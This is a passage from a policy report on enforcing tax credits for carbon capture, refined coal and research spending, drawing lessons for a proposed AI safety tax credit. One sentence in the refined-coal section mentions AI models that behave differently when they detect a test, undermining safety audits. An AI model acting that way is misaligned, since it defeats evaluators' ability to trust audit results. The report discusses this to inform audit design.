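| No approved plan at the time | 25 | $893.9 million |
| No approved plan, and IRS disallowed the whole credit | 14 | About $531 million |

About 87% of the money therefore went to claims that broke the rule, at least until the IRS examined them. Only three of the ten companies had an approved plan by the time of the review.

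The IRS had examined 17 of the 25 returns without a plan and rejected the credit entirely in 14, and three of the ten companies still had open audits. By value, it had disallowed 59% of the improper claims. That is slightly below the 64% chance of detection at which, without a penalty, real work started to pay the developer in the earlier example better than paperwork, even though the fault in the carbon claims was easy to find. The companies lacked a document that the EPA posts on its public website, so no expert was needed to see through misleading paperwork.

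The IRS and the EPA did not routinely compare their records. No rule or agreement required the IRS to tell the EPA who had claimed the credit or for how many tons, and the EPA could not check the tax returns itself because they are confidential. IRS examiners could have consulted the EPA's website, but neither their manual nor the instructions for the tax form suggested that they contact the EPA. The IRS had suggested that audits in progress had caused a temporary mismatch between the two agencies' records, but the inspector general rejected this explanation because companies had claimed credits for carbon that they never reported to the EPA.

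The missing approvals do not prove that the companies stored no carbon. The inspector general's staff compared documents and took no measurements at the wells, so a company could have kept every ton underground and still broken the rule. Many companies and other interested parties had asked the IRS to accept a different method of proving storage, and in January 2021 the Treasury allowed oil-recovery projects to follow an international industry standard instead of an EPA plan. Some claims that would have broken the earlier rule could then qualify if the company followed the standard and an independent engineer or geologist certified its records.

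Claims for carbon that was not in the ground could also total more than $893.9 million. An approved plan describes how a company intends to measure its storage, and a company with a good plan can still report the wrong number. The review shows how often large claimants ignored a condition of the credit, but it does not estimate how much carbon escaped.

### Repairs, staff losses and slow audits

The IRS has since closed the most obvious gap. GAO reports that companies claiming the credit for permanent storage must now attach the approved plan to their tax return or link to it on the EPA's website. Since December 2023, a company has also had to register and pass a basic eligibility check before it can sell the credit or receive it in cash, two options Congress added in 2022.

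It is too early to know how well these repairs work. The 2022 rules first applied to tax year 2023, and companies generally filed those returns in 2024. The IRS began selecting them for audit in 2025 and had finished few of the audits by April 2026. The number of corporate claims more than tripled between 2019 and 2023. From 2008 to January 2026, the IRS division for large businesses audited the credit on only 53 returns from 18 taxpayers, partly because few taxpayers claimed it in the early years.

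The IRS, the EPA and the Department of Energy lost many staff in the year before GAO's review. Some of the IRS's specialists in the credit left, and the loss of managers delayed the selection and processing of returns for audit. IRS officials told GAO that they could still audit high-risk claims, but GAO doubted that the three agencies could keep sharing information and acting on it in time. The EPA approved no new monitoring plans for several months after October 2025, which its officials attributed to a reorganisation.

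Selling a credit also makes it harder for the IRS to recover the money if the claim was wrong. Suppose a company expects a $10 million credit and sells it to a bank for $9 million before filing its own tax return. The bank uses the credit to reduce its tax. Two years later, an IRS examiner finds that the carbon did not qualify. The seller has the site records and may have spent the cash. GAO lists this as a distinct risk. It lists another for credits paid in cash, which have a worse history of improper payments than ordinary credits. IRS officials said they had found and stopped some early fraud involving transferable credits.

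A refundable or transferable safety credit, which Haykel suggests for loss-making developers, would carry the same risks. Either the government would have to verify the claim before the sale, or the law would have to specify which company repays.

Better enforcement would not settle whether the credit leads to additional carbon capture. Congress has never stated the credit's purpose in writing, and it has not told any agency to evaluate whether the credit works. GAO infers three possible goals from other documents: lower emissions, better capture technology, and good jobs. Companies have built and planned more capture plants since 2008, but nobody has established how many they would have built without the credit. The doubt is greatest for oil recovery, which companies practised before the credit existed and which earns them money from the extra oil. Even so, new oil-recovery projects since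 July 2025 have earned the same credit rate as permanent storage, which usually brings in much less income apart from the credit.

GAO therefore asks Congress to have agencies collect the data needed to find windfalls, including what companies earn from capture apart from the credit. Grants let the government choose individual projects, but their results have also been mixed. The Department of Energy spent $1.1 billion on nine large demonstration projects between 2010 and 2017. Those at coal plants generally did worse than those at other industrial sites, largely because the projects' economics changed.

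### Government engineers and product claims

Carbon used in products gets a much stricter check. The company has to show how much its process reduces emissions compared with the usual American way of making the same product. It expresses this reduction as a displacement factor, which determines how many of its captured tons earn the credit. In GAO's example, a plant that captures 12,500 tons with a factor of 0.4 earns the credit on 5,000 tons, or $425,000 at $85 per ton.

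The company must send this analysis to the IRS and the Department of Energy before it may claim the credit. The department's reviewers check the method and the data, and the IRS then approves or rejects the analysis. Officials told GAO that the IRS had always followed the department's advice, so in practice the technical reviewers decide. IRS officials prefer this arrangement because they find it easier to correct an analysis at this stage than in an audit years later.

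Between 2021 and January 2026, companies submitted 54 original requests and 45 resubmissions. Of the 54, the IRS had approved 26 and rejected 22, almost half of those it had decided, while 6 were pending. Common faults were an unsuitable comparison product, mistakes in mathematics or method, and inappropriate or poorly documented data. A rejection is not a finding of fraud, and some companies later corrected their work. But without the review, many of the rejected companies would presumably have claimed an amount that their analysis did not support, and the IRS would have had to find the error afterwards.

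The review also delays honest companies. A company must collect data from a new plant until the end of the tax year before it can apply, even if the plant opened in February. If the application fails, the company usually has to start again at the back of the queue. If approval comes too late for the original tax return, the company can claim the credit on an amended one, but it cannot then sell the credit for the first time. Developers and others whom GAO interviewed said that these delays made it hard to attract investors. They have an interest in faster payment, but GAO agreed that the agencies could save time and still do the full review, for instance by letting companies fix limited errors before rejecting their applications.

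The agencies disagreed with five of GAO's six recommendations, and the IRS partly accepted the other. The agencies' current agreement bars the Department of Energy from reviewing a draft or hinting at whether an application will succeed. This keeps the reviewers from advising the companies they judge, a problem that any AI auditor who also sells advice would face.

### Private certificates for stored carbon

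In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of its greenhouse gas reporting programme, including the part that covers stored carbon. According to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), the proposal would end reporting obligations for 46 categories of emitters and other facilities. Companies that store carbon would lose the system they use to prove their claims.

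The Treasury and the IRS responded in December 2025 with Notice 2026-1, *Safe Harbor for the Credit for Carbon Oxide Sequestration under Section 45Q*. It created a safe harbour, which treats a company that meets certain conditions as having followed the normal rules. If the EPA did not open its online reporting tool for 2025 by 10 June 2026, a company could give its annual report to an independent engineer or geologist instead. That person must be licensed or registered in any one state, swear to be independent of the company, and certify under penalty of perjury that the report is accurate and complete and that the storage followed the EPA's rules. The notice does not prevent the company from choosing and paying the certifier.

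In February 2026 the Carbon Capture Coalition (2026) asked the Treasury to extend the safe harbour beyond 2025 and to let oil-recovery projects keep using the EPA's reporting rules. Notice 2026-50, issued on 14 August, made both changes. Steptoe (2026) explains that the safe harbour now applies to any year for which the EPA does not open the tool by 31 March of the following year. The safe harbour lasts until the end of the year in which the Treasury issues new guidance or proposes permanent rules. Companies can also use the private certificate to calculate how much credit they must repay if stored carbon leaks.

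The August notice gives private certifiers only part of the job. A company still needs a monitoring plan approved by the EPA, and a private engineer cannot approve a new one. If the EPA stops approving plans, existing sites could keep claiming the credit, but a new site might have no recognised way to qualify, even with a permit to inject carbon. A tax credit that depends on another agency's approval can therefore become unusable for newcomers even if the tax law stays the same.

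The EPA has since postponed its decision on the programme again, and on 8 October 2026 it moved the deadline for 2025 reports from 30 October to 10 March 2027 (EPA 2026). Many companies had to file their 2025 tax returns by mid-October at the latest, so they could claim the credit months before their EPA reports were due. The reporting tool was still closed when GAO checked in March, so a private certificate may be the only outside check on the volumes in those claims when the IRS receives them.

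Supporters and critics disagree over whether the temporary arrangement should last. The Carbon Business Council, a trade group, urged the IRS on 29 October to make it permanent, according to Targeted News Service. A week earlier, the energy research group IEEFA had warned in *Planned Treasury rule change could hide billions in CO2 tax credit claims* that companies could decide for themselves what to publish about their storage. Companies must keep the certified reports, and an IRS examiner can demand them, so IEEFA goes too far in adding that even the IRS could not verify claims without the EPA's programme. But the examiner would no longer have a separate government record to compare with the company's. Outsiders would lose even more, because they might no longer have the kind of public figures that prompted Senator Menendez's question in 2019.

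Private certification may prove accurate. Oil-recovery projects already use it under the industry standard, and an engineer who lies risks prosecution and losing their career. However, GAO gives no rejection or error rate for private certificates to compare with the 22 rejections by government reviewers. To find an error rate, someone would have to remeasure what the certifiers approved, as researchers have done with power plants that earned a credit for refined coal.

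### From tons of carbon to AI safety

Because there are so few frontier developers, a safety credit, like the carbon capture credit, would probably pay most of its money to a small number of claimants. That makes the failure of 2010 to 2019 easy to avoid. The law could require each auditor to send its result directly to the IRS, which could check every large claim against those results before granting the credit. This would confirm that the developer had passed a recognised audit, but not that the audit was thorough.

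Slow tax audits would do more damage in AI than in carbon storage. A storage site is still there when an examiner opens a three-year-old return, and instruments can still detect a leak. An AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then, and the examiner would have to judge old test records for a system that nobody uses. Review before payment would avoid this problem, but developers update their models often, so an AI law would need a rule for when an update requires a new audit. For carbon products, an approval generally remains valid for one or two more years unless the displacement factor drops by more than 0.05, but no single number measures how much an update has changed an AI model's safety.

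The carbon capture credit pays by the ton. Two engineers with the same meter readings should arrive at similar amounts of stored carbon, and a company that stores twice as much earns twice the credit. AI safety has no agreed unit. An auditor can count the tests a model passed or the security controls around it, but doubling the number of tests does not halve the risk. Legislators would have to base an AI credit on something else, such as money spent or a standard met, and neither measures how much harm the credit prevented.

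Even a count of tons measures only part of what the public wants from carbon capture. For underground storage, the credit pays for the carbon that stays underground, without subtracting the emissions from building and running the capture plant. GAO found no readily available data on those emissions. Claims for products made from captured carbon come closer to measuring the real benefit because they compare the company's process with the ordinary one, but many applicants got that comparison wrong. An AI safety audit would also need to compare a model with something, either another model or a chosen level of acceptable risk. The Department of Energy has published standard comparisons for several common carbon products, such as nitrogen fertiliser, but AI auditors have no equivalent that developers and governments all accept.

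## Field measurements of the refined coal credit

Refined coal earned a different American tax credit, and its effects on emissions, unlike the results of privately certified carbon storage, have been independently remeasured. Companies claimed the credit based on tests that showed their coal burned more cleanly. Two economists then examined emissions from the power stations that burned it and found that pollution had fallen by much less than the law required.

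### What the credit paid for

Refined coal is coal that a company has treated, usually by spraying it with additives such as calcium bromide and cement kiln dust shortly before a power station burns it. The bromide helps turn the mercury in the coal into a form that the station's pollution controls can trap. In *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?* (2019), Prest and Krupnick of the research institute Resources for the Future found no equally clear reason why the treatment should reduce nitrogen oxides or sulphur dioxide, the other two pollutants the law covered.

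The credit was worth $6.27 a ton in 2010 and rose with inflation to $7.38 in 2021. A refining facility could earn it for ten years. To qualify, the coal had to release at least 20% less nitrogen oxides than untreated coal, and at least 40% less of either sulphur dioxide or mercury.

When Congress created the credit in 2004, the target for cutting sulphur dioxide or mercury emissions was only 20%, but the treatment also had to raise the coal's market value by at least half. Hardly anyone claimed it. In 2008 Congress dropped the market-value condition for new facilities and raised the target to 40%. According to GAO's *Refined Coal Production Tax Credit* (2021), claims then grew from $9 million for 2010 to about $1.6 billion for 2019, and totalled about $8.9 billion from 2010 to 2020.

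The old condition was probably too strict, because most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to people who don't buy coal, and power stations did not yet have to control mercury. But it did mean that a customer had to value the product. After 2008, a refiner typically bought a station's coal, treated it on site and sold it back for $0.75 to $2 a ton less than it had paid. The station profited from burning refined coal, so it had little reason to check whether the coal was any cleaner.

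### Three ways to qualify

Notice 2010-54, in the IRS's *Bulletin No. 2010-40* (2010), gave companies three ways to demonstrate the reductions:

- **Field test.** The company burns both coals in a commercial-sized boiler and compares the readings from a continuous emissions monitor. Each coal needs at least three hours at a steady, nearly full load.
- **Pilot-scale test.** The company has both coals burned in a small experimental furnace, provided that the method accurately measures the reduction a commercial boiler would achieve.
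- **Laboratory analysis.** A laboratory measures how much sulphur or mercury the coal contains. For nitrogen oxides, which depend on how the coal burns, the analysis also needs a method such as computer modelling.

A company that used a field test did not have to give the IRS any further proof of the reduction, but the IRS could ask for more if the company used one of the other methods. A licensed engineer unrelated to the company had to sign for both field and pilot-scale tests under penalty of perjury.

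Companies had to renew the result every six months, but they rarely needed to burn any coal to do so. If the refining process had not changed, they only had to show that the sulphur and mercury content of both coals was within 10% of the earlier figures. This check could detect a change in the coal but not whether the additive had stopped working, because the additive acts on mercury during burning and does not remove it from the coal beforehand. A facility could therefore claim the credit for ten years on the basis of one emissions test.

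Most companies seem to have chosen the small furnace. A company can ask the IRS for a private letter ruling on how the law applies to its plans. GAO examined 82 of these requests, and in 65 the company asked the IRS to accept a pilot-scale test. Martin (2019), in *Refined coal credits draw fire*, reports that one facility at the University of North Dakota did most of the testing. Its staff told GAO that they followed the companies' protocols, including how much additive to use and how to burn the coal. They could adjust the furnace to imitate a particular power station, but did not check that the conditions a company specified matched the station's.

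The tests were also tiny, typically at scales from 1:10,000 to more than 1:100,000, according to the facility's staff. Officials at the Department of Energy's laboratory told GAO that the effect of refined coal on mercury capture is not well understood, especially in tests smaller than a tenth of full size. An industry group said that a small furnace cannot easily reproduce the rapid cooling of gases in a real power station.

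IRS reviewers had little ability to notice such problems. The office that issued the rulings did not always have engineers available, and a senior official told GAO that reviewers largely had to accept what companies told them. They had no equivalent of the Department of Energy's review of carbon products. Resources, the institute's magazine, reported that the laboratory tests for refined coal "rarely fail". Companies may submit only coal that they expect to pass, so this alone proves little, but it left the government unable to tell good coal from bad.

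### How much pollution fell

Prest and Krupnick combined government records of hourly monitor readings at power stations, the fuel each boiler burned each month, and the pollution controls installed. Their data cover 639 boilers at 287 stations from January 2016 to November 2018 and account for more than 90% of the coal burned for power in the United States.

They estimated how many pounds of each pollutant a boiler emitted per unit of heat in the fuel, with separate rates for refined coal, ordinary coal and other fuels. They also separated boilers with pollution controls from those without, because otherwise a station that installed controls after switching to refined coal would make the coal look cleaner than it was. At one station in their data, nitrogen oxide emissions hardly changed for more than a year after the switch, then fell when the station installed a new control device.

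The table gives the results for boilers with controls for the pollutant in question. A low p-value means the data are hard to reconcile with the possibility named at the top of the column, and researchers usually use 0.05 as the cutoff.

| Pollutant | Required cut | Estimated cut | p-value: no cut at all | p-value: required cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 20% | 12.5% | 0.035 | 0.077 |
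| Sulphur dioxide | 40% | 2.3% | 0.368 | below 0.001 |
| Mercury | 40% | 24.1% | below 0.001 | 0.018 |

Refined coal reduced nitrogen oxides and mercury by only about three-fifths of the required amount. For a boiler that would emit 280,000 pounds of nitrogen oxides a month with ordinary coal, these estimates imply about 245,000 pounds with refined coal, while the law required a cut to 224,000. Mercury fell by 2.9% at boilers without mercury controls, which supplied more than half of the observations, so Prest and Krupnick describe the overall reductions as about half of the requirement or less. Nitrogen oxides fell by 60% at boilers without controls for them, but that figure comes from a single power station.

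Operators chose whether to burn refined coal, so the stations that burned it might have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways. To reduce this problem, Prest and Krupnick repeated the analysis with only the 78 boilers that had burned both kinds of coal. The estimated cuts rose slightly, to 15.5% for nitrogen oxides and 28.2% for mercury. The evidence of a shortfall in nitrogen oxides became weak (p = 0.25), but the shortfalls in sulphur dioxide and mercury remained.

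A company had to meet the nitrogen oxides target and one of the other two, so success was less likely than it appears from any single row of the table. Prest and Krupnick recalculated their estimates 1,000 times on randomly resampled data. For boilers with all three kinds of control, the average reductions met the combined requirement in about 1 in 1,000 recalculations, or 11 in 1,000 when they used only the boilers that had burned both coals.

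Some stations could have complied even if the average station did not. Where the data allowed, Prest and Krupnick estimated the effect at individual boilers, 47 for nitrogen oxides, 48 for sulphur dioxide and 26 for mercury. Fewer than a fifth met the nitrogen oxides target, one met the sulphur dioxide target, and another met the mercury target. None met the combination that the law required. At one station that switched in November 2016, nitrogen oxides rose by 10% and mercury by nearly 60%, with no new equipment or change in the coal to explain it. These boilers are only part of the industry, so some stations elsewhere may have complied.

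### The case for testing in a small furnace

Three of the four producers that GAO interviewed defended pilot-scale tests on scientific grounds. Emissions from a power station depend on many conditions that change from hour to hour. In a small furnace, the tester can hold those conditions constant and attribute any difference to the coal. One producer said field tests were not viable because it could not ensure that a station would keep its operating conditions constant. Another said some stations refused field tests because they believed federal rules barred them from switching off their mercury controls.

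The scientific argument for testing in a small furnace is sound if the aim is to find out whether an additive can work, but the public was paying for reductions at power stations. Ranajit Sahu, an expert who reviewed a Reuters investigation of refined coal, told the news agency that modest changes in combustion could "easily" overwhelm any benefit from the treatment, Global News reported. If ordinary variation in a power station can cancel the benefit, a test that removes the variation cannot show how much cleaner the air will be.

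The practical objections are weaker. Stations did not have to switch off their controls, because the IRS also accepted measurements taken downstream of them, as long as the controls ran the same way for both coals. EPA officials added that the mercury rule limits average emissions over 30 days and does not require the controls to run continuously. The IRS had pointed out that a company could test in any commercial boiler with a monitor, even one that would never burn the coal the company sold.

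For nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, a company could use an even simpler method and compare a station's average emissions over 24 months with ordinary coal to its average over 6 months with refined coal. This would not hold every condition constant, but a few unusual hours affect a long comparison less, and Prest and Krupnick showed that statistical methods can account for some of the remaining differences.

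In June 2019 three senators urged the IRS to require field tests with continuous monitors. That would have been better, but a company could still have chosen a favourable boiler and three favourable hours. Prest and Krupnick proposed that existing claimants submit their records from before and after the switch to refined coal, and that new ones run controlled experiments at power stations. Martin reports that the IRS was reluctant to spend time rewriting rules for a credit that had nearly expired.

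### Lawful claims and cleaner air

A company could follow the rules without making the air cleaner. Suppose its refined coal cuts nitrogen oxides by 20% in a fair test. The power station then saves money by using less ammonia in its pollution controls, and its emissions return to their old level. The IRS compared refined and unrefined coal under the same operating conditions, so it might still have accepted the claim, even though the public would have paid for no reduction in emissions.

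Prest and Krupnick therefore treat legal compliance and real effect as separate questions. Their measurements are best suited to assessing real effect, since they include anything a station did differently when it burned refined coal. The measurements bear on legal compliance only if stations operated similarly with both coals. As far as the records show, they did. Stations ran their adjustable nitrogen oxide controls for similar numbers of hours with either coal, and changes in sulphur content did not explain the missing reduction in sulphur dioxide. But the records did not include the amount of ammonia stations used, or the mercury content of about 80% of coal deliveries. Prest and Krupnick accept that their results may not be enough to deny anyone the credit.

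The companies also faced some legal risk. Each had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that its fuel would achieve the required cuts when a customer burned it to make steam, not just that a sample had passed a test. The IRS had selected only 26 returns for audit since 2010, while companies filed 289 electronically for 2010 to 2020. Some of the audits compared furnace results with data from power stations, but GAO could not publish the findings because of tax confidentiality.

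The IRS also denied credits on different grounds to the members of Cross Refined Coal. It argued that the company was not a genuine partnership, in part because it could never have made a profit without the credit. The Tax Court ruled against the IRS, and a federal appeals court agreed in August 2022 in an opinion by Judge Katsas. Investors could therefore earn the credit through a business that would not have existed without it.

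### What the money bought

Almost none of the refining would have happened without the credit. Congress let the credit expire at the end of 2021, after bills to extend it had failed. Refined coal had reached a record 162 million tons that year and supplied 31% of coal-fired electricity. Production dropped to nearly zero in the first quarter of 2022, according to *U.S. refined coal production and consumption declines* (2022) from EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. EIA attributes most of the fall in refined coal's share of generation to the end of the credit. If power stations had valued refined coal for its own sake, more of them would presumably have kept buying it.

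Far less of the reduction in pollution was additional. In GAO's interviews, representatives of all eight power stations said that refined coal was one of several tools they used to comply with federal pollution rules. Without it, the stations might have met the same limits another way. Some stations also belonged to emissions trading schemes, in which a station that pollutes less can sell its spare permits to one that pollutes more. When a scheme's overall limit is binding, a reduction at one station only moves the pollution elsewhere.

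The credit also kept some coal-fired stations open longer by making them cheaper to run. In March 2020 *Resources* described Prest and Krupnick's simulation of the effects in 2030 of extending the credit. In the simulation, the harm from extra carbon dioxide exceeded the health benefits of cleaner air at the stations that burned refined coal. Lower output at other stations made the overall benefit positive but small. The published version of their paper, *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?* (2020), put the policy's costs at more than seven times its benefits. That ratio depends on predictions about the electricity market and on the value placed on carbon emissions, so it is less certain than the measured shortfall.

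Even full compliance might not have justified the cost, because the law let companies choose whether to reduce sulphur dioxide or mercury. In the 2019 version, Prest and Krupnick estimated that meeting the targets for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide would produce benefits of about $30 per ton of coal. Meeting the targets for nitrogen oxides and mercury would produce only $1.80, although this leaves out some harms from mercury that the government could not value in money. Most companies aimed for mercury, which was easier to reduce. An AI safety credit that covers many kinds of work, as ARI's does, would give developers a similar reason to choose the cheapest kind.

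No federal agency has reviewed whether the refined coal credit achieved its purpose. In 2021, GAO recommended a joint review, but only if Congress extended the credit. The Treasury and the IRS replied in 2022 that they did not plan to conduct one, and GAO still lists all four of its recommendations as open.

### When the claimant arranges the test

The model of real work and paperwork does not cover this case. Refiners built equipment, treated millions of tons of coal and paid for real tests, and GAO does not suggest that the test facility misreported its results. A heavier penalty for false evidence would have made little difference where the evidence was true but the government could learn little from it about power stations.

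Using independent testers didn't solve the problem either. In one case described in an IRS private letter ruling, a company working with the claimant hired a university research centre it had worked with for several years, and an outside engineer had to sign the results. But the refiner still decided how the facility would treat and burn the coal. An AI developer could get an equally honest and uninformative result if it chose which version of a model an auditor tested, with which safeguards and on which tasks. Models that behave differently when they detect a test could make the result even less informative.

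A credit that depends on a test therefore needs someone other than the claimant to set the test conditions, and someone to measure the product later in ordinary use. Prest and Krupnick could measure refined coal this way only because power stations already had to monitor their emissions for other reasons, and the government did not record refined coal as a separate fuel until 2016. By the time Prest and Krupnick released their first results in June 2019, companies had claimed about $7.2 billion for the years up to 2018. AI developers hold most of the records of how their models behave in use, so a law would have to give auditors access to those records before the first payment and for as long as the credit lasts.

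## Studies of research tax credits

Captured carbon and refined coal are physical products, so an outsider can weigh or test them. ARI's credit for safety spending would instead pay for research, as ordinary research tax credits have for decades. Economists have estimated how much new research those credits produce and how much of the claimed research is ordinary spending relabeled as research.

### A British tax relief and its effect on patents

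The strongest evidence in favour comes from the United Kingdom, which lets companies deduct more than they spend on research. In August 2008 the government doubled the size limits for a more generous version of the relief for small and medium-sized companies, raising the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. Companies within the limits could deduct an extra 75% of their research costs, and larger companies an extra 30%. At the 28% tax rate of the time, the extra deductions saved profitable companies about 21p and 8p respectively per pound spent on research.

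*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) compared companies just below the new asset limit with companies just above it. A company with €85 million of assets is much like one with €87 million, and no other government programme used the same limits, so a sudden difference in research at the limit probably comes from the relief. Companies could have distorted the comparison by shrinking to qualify, so the economists used their assets in 2007, before the change took effect.

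Companies that gained the better relief did more research and filed about 76% more patents, and the effects lasted up to seven years. The percentage is large partly because the starting average was low, at 0.066 patents per company. The patents are better evidence than the spending, because a company can report more research by reclassifying other costs as research, but it had no tax reason to file a patent, since the relief didn't require one. The increase also held when the economists adjusted for the quality of the patents, for instance by counting later citations. Other companies working on similar technologies also patented more.

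From these results, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that the relief produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of lost tax between 2006 and 2011. They estimate that British companies would have done about 14% less research without it. In a 2016 version of the paper, they estimated about 10%, so the national total is less certain than the effect at the limit.

If a safety credit did as well, the $10 million in ARI's example would produce $20 million of new safety research, half of the $40 million the developer spends. The effect is likely to be smaller, because the British response was strongest among companies that probably had trouble raising money and could afford research only with the relief. A frontier developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can already afford a $40 million programme.

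*R&D tax relief advance clearances* (2025), from the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, reports the opposite pattern by company size. It estimates that each £1 of public money brought £2.40 to £2.70 of extra research under the scheme for large companies, but only £0.60 to £1.28 under the scheme for small ones. Some of this gap may be arithmetic, because a less generous scheme can show a higher return per £1 without changing companies' behaviour any more. If a quarter of the research is additional, a 10% subsidy buys £2.50 of new research per £1, while a 25% subsidy buys £1. ARI's rate is 25%, so half of the spending it subsidises would have to be additional for its credit to match the $2 in the British study.

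HMRC made both estimates, in 2019 and 2020, before it knew how many claims were wrong. Any evaluation that takes companies' reported spending at face value counts relabelled spending as new research.

### Drugs for rare diseases

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, Arbel's model for an AI credit, gave well-funded drug companies a credit that originally covered half the cost of clinical trials of drugs for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of these drugs in the following decades. If the credit was responsible, credits can work even for companies that aren't short of money, and the British results may understate how strongly large AI developers would respond.

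The number of approvals doesn't show the tax credit's effect, because the act also gave each approved drug seven years of protection from competitors, and drug science advanced in the meantime. *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), by the health economist Wesley Yin, measures research activity more directly by counting new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. The act led to a significant and lasting rise in trials for the more common of these diseases, but its effect was much more limited for the rarest, where even a successful drug would have few buyers.

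Yin's result supports Arbel's claim that a tax incentive can redirect research at well-funded companies, though it can't separate the effect of the credit from that of the protection against competitors. It also suggests that the incentive works best where a market already exists. In AI, that would favour safety work with some commercial value, such as making a model more reliable, over work on dangers that no customer pays to avoid.

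Drug companies also found a way to widen the category. The act generally treats a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, and a common disease can contain several groups of patients below that number. *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (Yin, 2009) found that the act increased research on these rare subdivisions of common diseases as well as on diseases that are themselves rare. Part of the subsidy went to markets that Congress had not considered neglected. This was not strictly relabelling, because the trials were real and some of the drugs may have helped patients. An AI developer could similarly split a commercially attractive project into pieces and present one of them as alignment or robustness research.

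### Relabelling by certified companies in China

China's InnoCom programme is closer to a credit for passing an audit than the British and American schemes are. It cuts profit tax to 15% for companies certified as high-technology enterprises. The normal rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33% until 2008, when the government set a common rate of 25%. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year to study how companies qualified.

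A company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research. Since 2008 the minimum has been 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. The company must also employ enough graduates and research staff, earn most of its revenue from high-technology products, and undergo a special audit.

Crossing the threshold can save a company far more in tax than the additional research it has to report. A large company with sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 20 million yuan pays 5 million yuan in tax if it reports 8.9 million yuan of research, just short of 3% of sales. If it reports another 100,000 yuan of research, it qualifies and its tax drops to 3 million yuan.

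Chen and colleagues found unusually few companies just below each threshold and unusually many just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Small companies bunched only at 6%, medium-sized ones only at 4% and large ones only at 3%. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low rates before 2008, did not bunch until the reform ended that advantage. If companies had ignored the thresholds, their number would have declined smoothly as the research share rose. By comparing the actual pattern with that smooth decline, the economists estimated that, among companies whose research share lay near the thresholds, the thresholds raised reported research in 2011 by 10% for small companies and 25% for large ones.

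Bunching shows that companies responded to the tax cut, but a company can reach 3% either by hiring researchers or by relabeling existing spending as research. Chinese accounting rules helped to distinguish the two because they place research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. These other expenses dropped sharply at the threshold, which should not happen if companies were only adding research. At large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. The drop appeared at each group's own threshold and not at the other groups' thresholds.

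A drop of this kind does not directly measure relabelling, since companies that apply may differ from those that do not. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the cost and benefit of real research against the cost of relabelling, and fitted it to the tax records. They estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. The estimate depends on how one interprets the drop in other expenses. Rather than relabelling, some companies may have moved money from administration into research, or begun to record research they had overlooked.

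The audit did stop some kinds of cheating. China's value-added tax leaves a trail of invoices between companies, which makes it hard to invent an expense, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that companies misreported their sales to reach the threshold. Companies still managed to relabel other spending as research, because the expenses and invoices were real and only the category was wrong. They note that an auditor may find this hard to spot.

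Even so, they do not conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. In their simulations, an ordinary credit produces more research for the money when companies have little reason to relabel, but a threshold can do better when relabelling is common, because fewer companies qualify and officials can examine each one more closely. This advantage would matter less in AI, where there are so few frontier developers that officials could examine all of them under either design. The programme as a whole could also be worth its cost despite the relabelling, if one company's research raises productivity enough at others.

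### Random checks of British claims

The Chinese share comes from a model, but British officials have measured wrong claims by investigating a random sample of claims in detail, a method called a random enquiry. They use the results to estimate the share of all claims that are wrong. Ordinary tax audits can't show how common wrong claims are, because examiners choose the ones that look suspicious.

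The first random enquiries raised the estimate of error and fraud for 2020-21 from £336 million to £1.13 billion, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023). The table shows the share of the money that went to claims, or parts of claims, that broke the rules, using figures from HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) and its annual report of July 2026.

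| Year | All research reliefs | Small-company schemes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 16.7% | 24.4% | Random enquiries |
| 2021-22 | 17.6% | 25.8% | Random enquiries |
| 2022-23 | 9.9% | 14.7% | Random enquiries |
| 2023-24 | 6.4% | 11.1% | Random enquiries |
| 2024-25 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |
| 2025-26 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |

For 2023-24, HMRC sampled 350 claims from small and medium-sized companies and had finished investigating 334 when it made its estimate. It found that 109 of those, almost a third, broke the rules at least in part. HMRC estimates that the overall rate for that year was between 3.8% and 11.1%. The latest figure, £475 million for 2025-26, applies the older results to newer spending, so it can't yet show whether behaviour has changed since.

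At the peak in 2021-22, companies had done no qualifying research in 30% of the sampled claims. In another 21%, they had done some but claimed too much. Hotels and restaurants had the worst record, with 91% of the value of their claims breaking the rules. Yet fewer than 10% of the cases showed signs of fraud. Many companies had made mistakes or taken too little care, and HMRC warns that some paid advisers encourage speculative claims in return for a large share of the money. In one HMRC illustration, an adviser persuades a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research.

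HMRC responded by raising the number of staff who check research claims from about 100 in 2020-21 to more than 500 by 2024. It checked 17% of claims in 2023-24, up from 10% the year before. Since August 2023, companies have had to describe their research projects on a special form and name any adviser who helped with the claim. Before then, about half sent nothing beyond the claim itself. The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021-22 to 65,690 for 2022-23, and their value fell most in sectors where HMRC would not expect much research.

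These measures probably account for much of the fall in the error rate. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because HMRC introduced them at about the same time and the government was also changing the reliefs. The measures also burden honest companies. The average check took 246 days in 2023-24, and 23% of checks led to no correction.

HMRC has also offered small first-time claimants advance approval of their research, but only about 80 of roughly 11,500 eligible companies applied in 2023-24. HMRC observes that a company planning a doubtful claim has good reason to avoid a voluntary check. Advance approval of AI safety claims would have the same weakness unless the law made it compulsory, as it does for claims involving products made from captured carbon.

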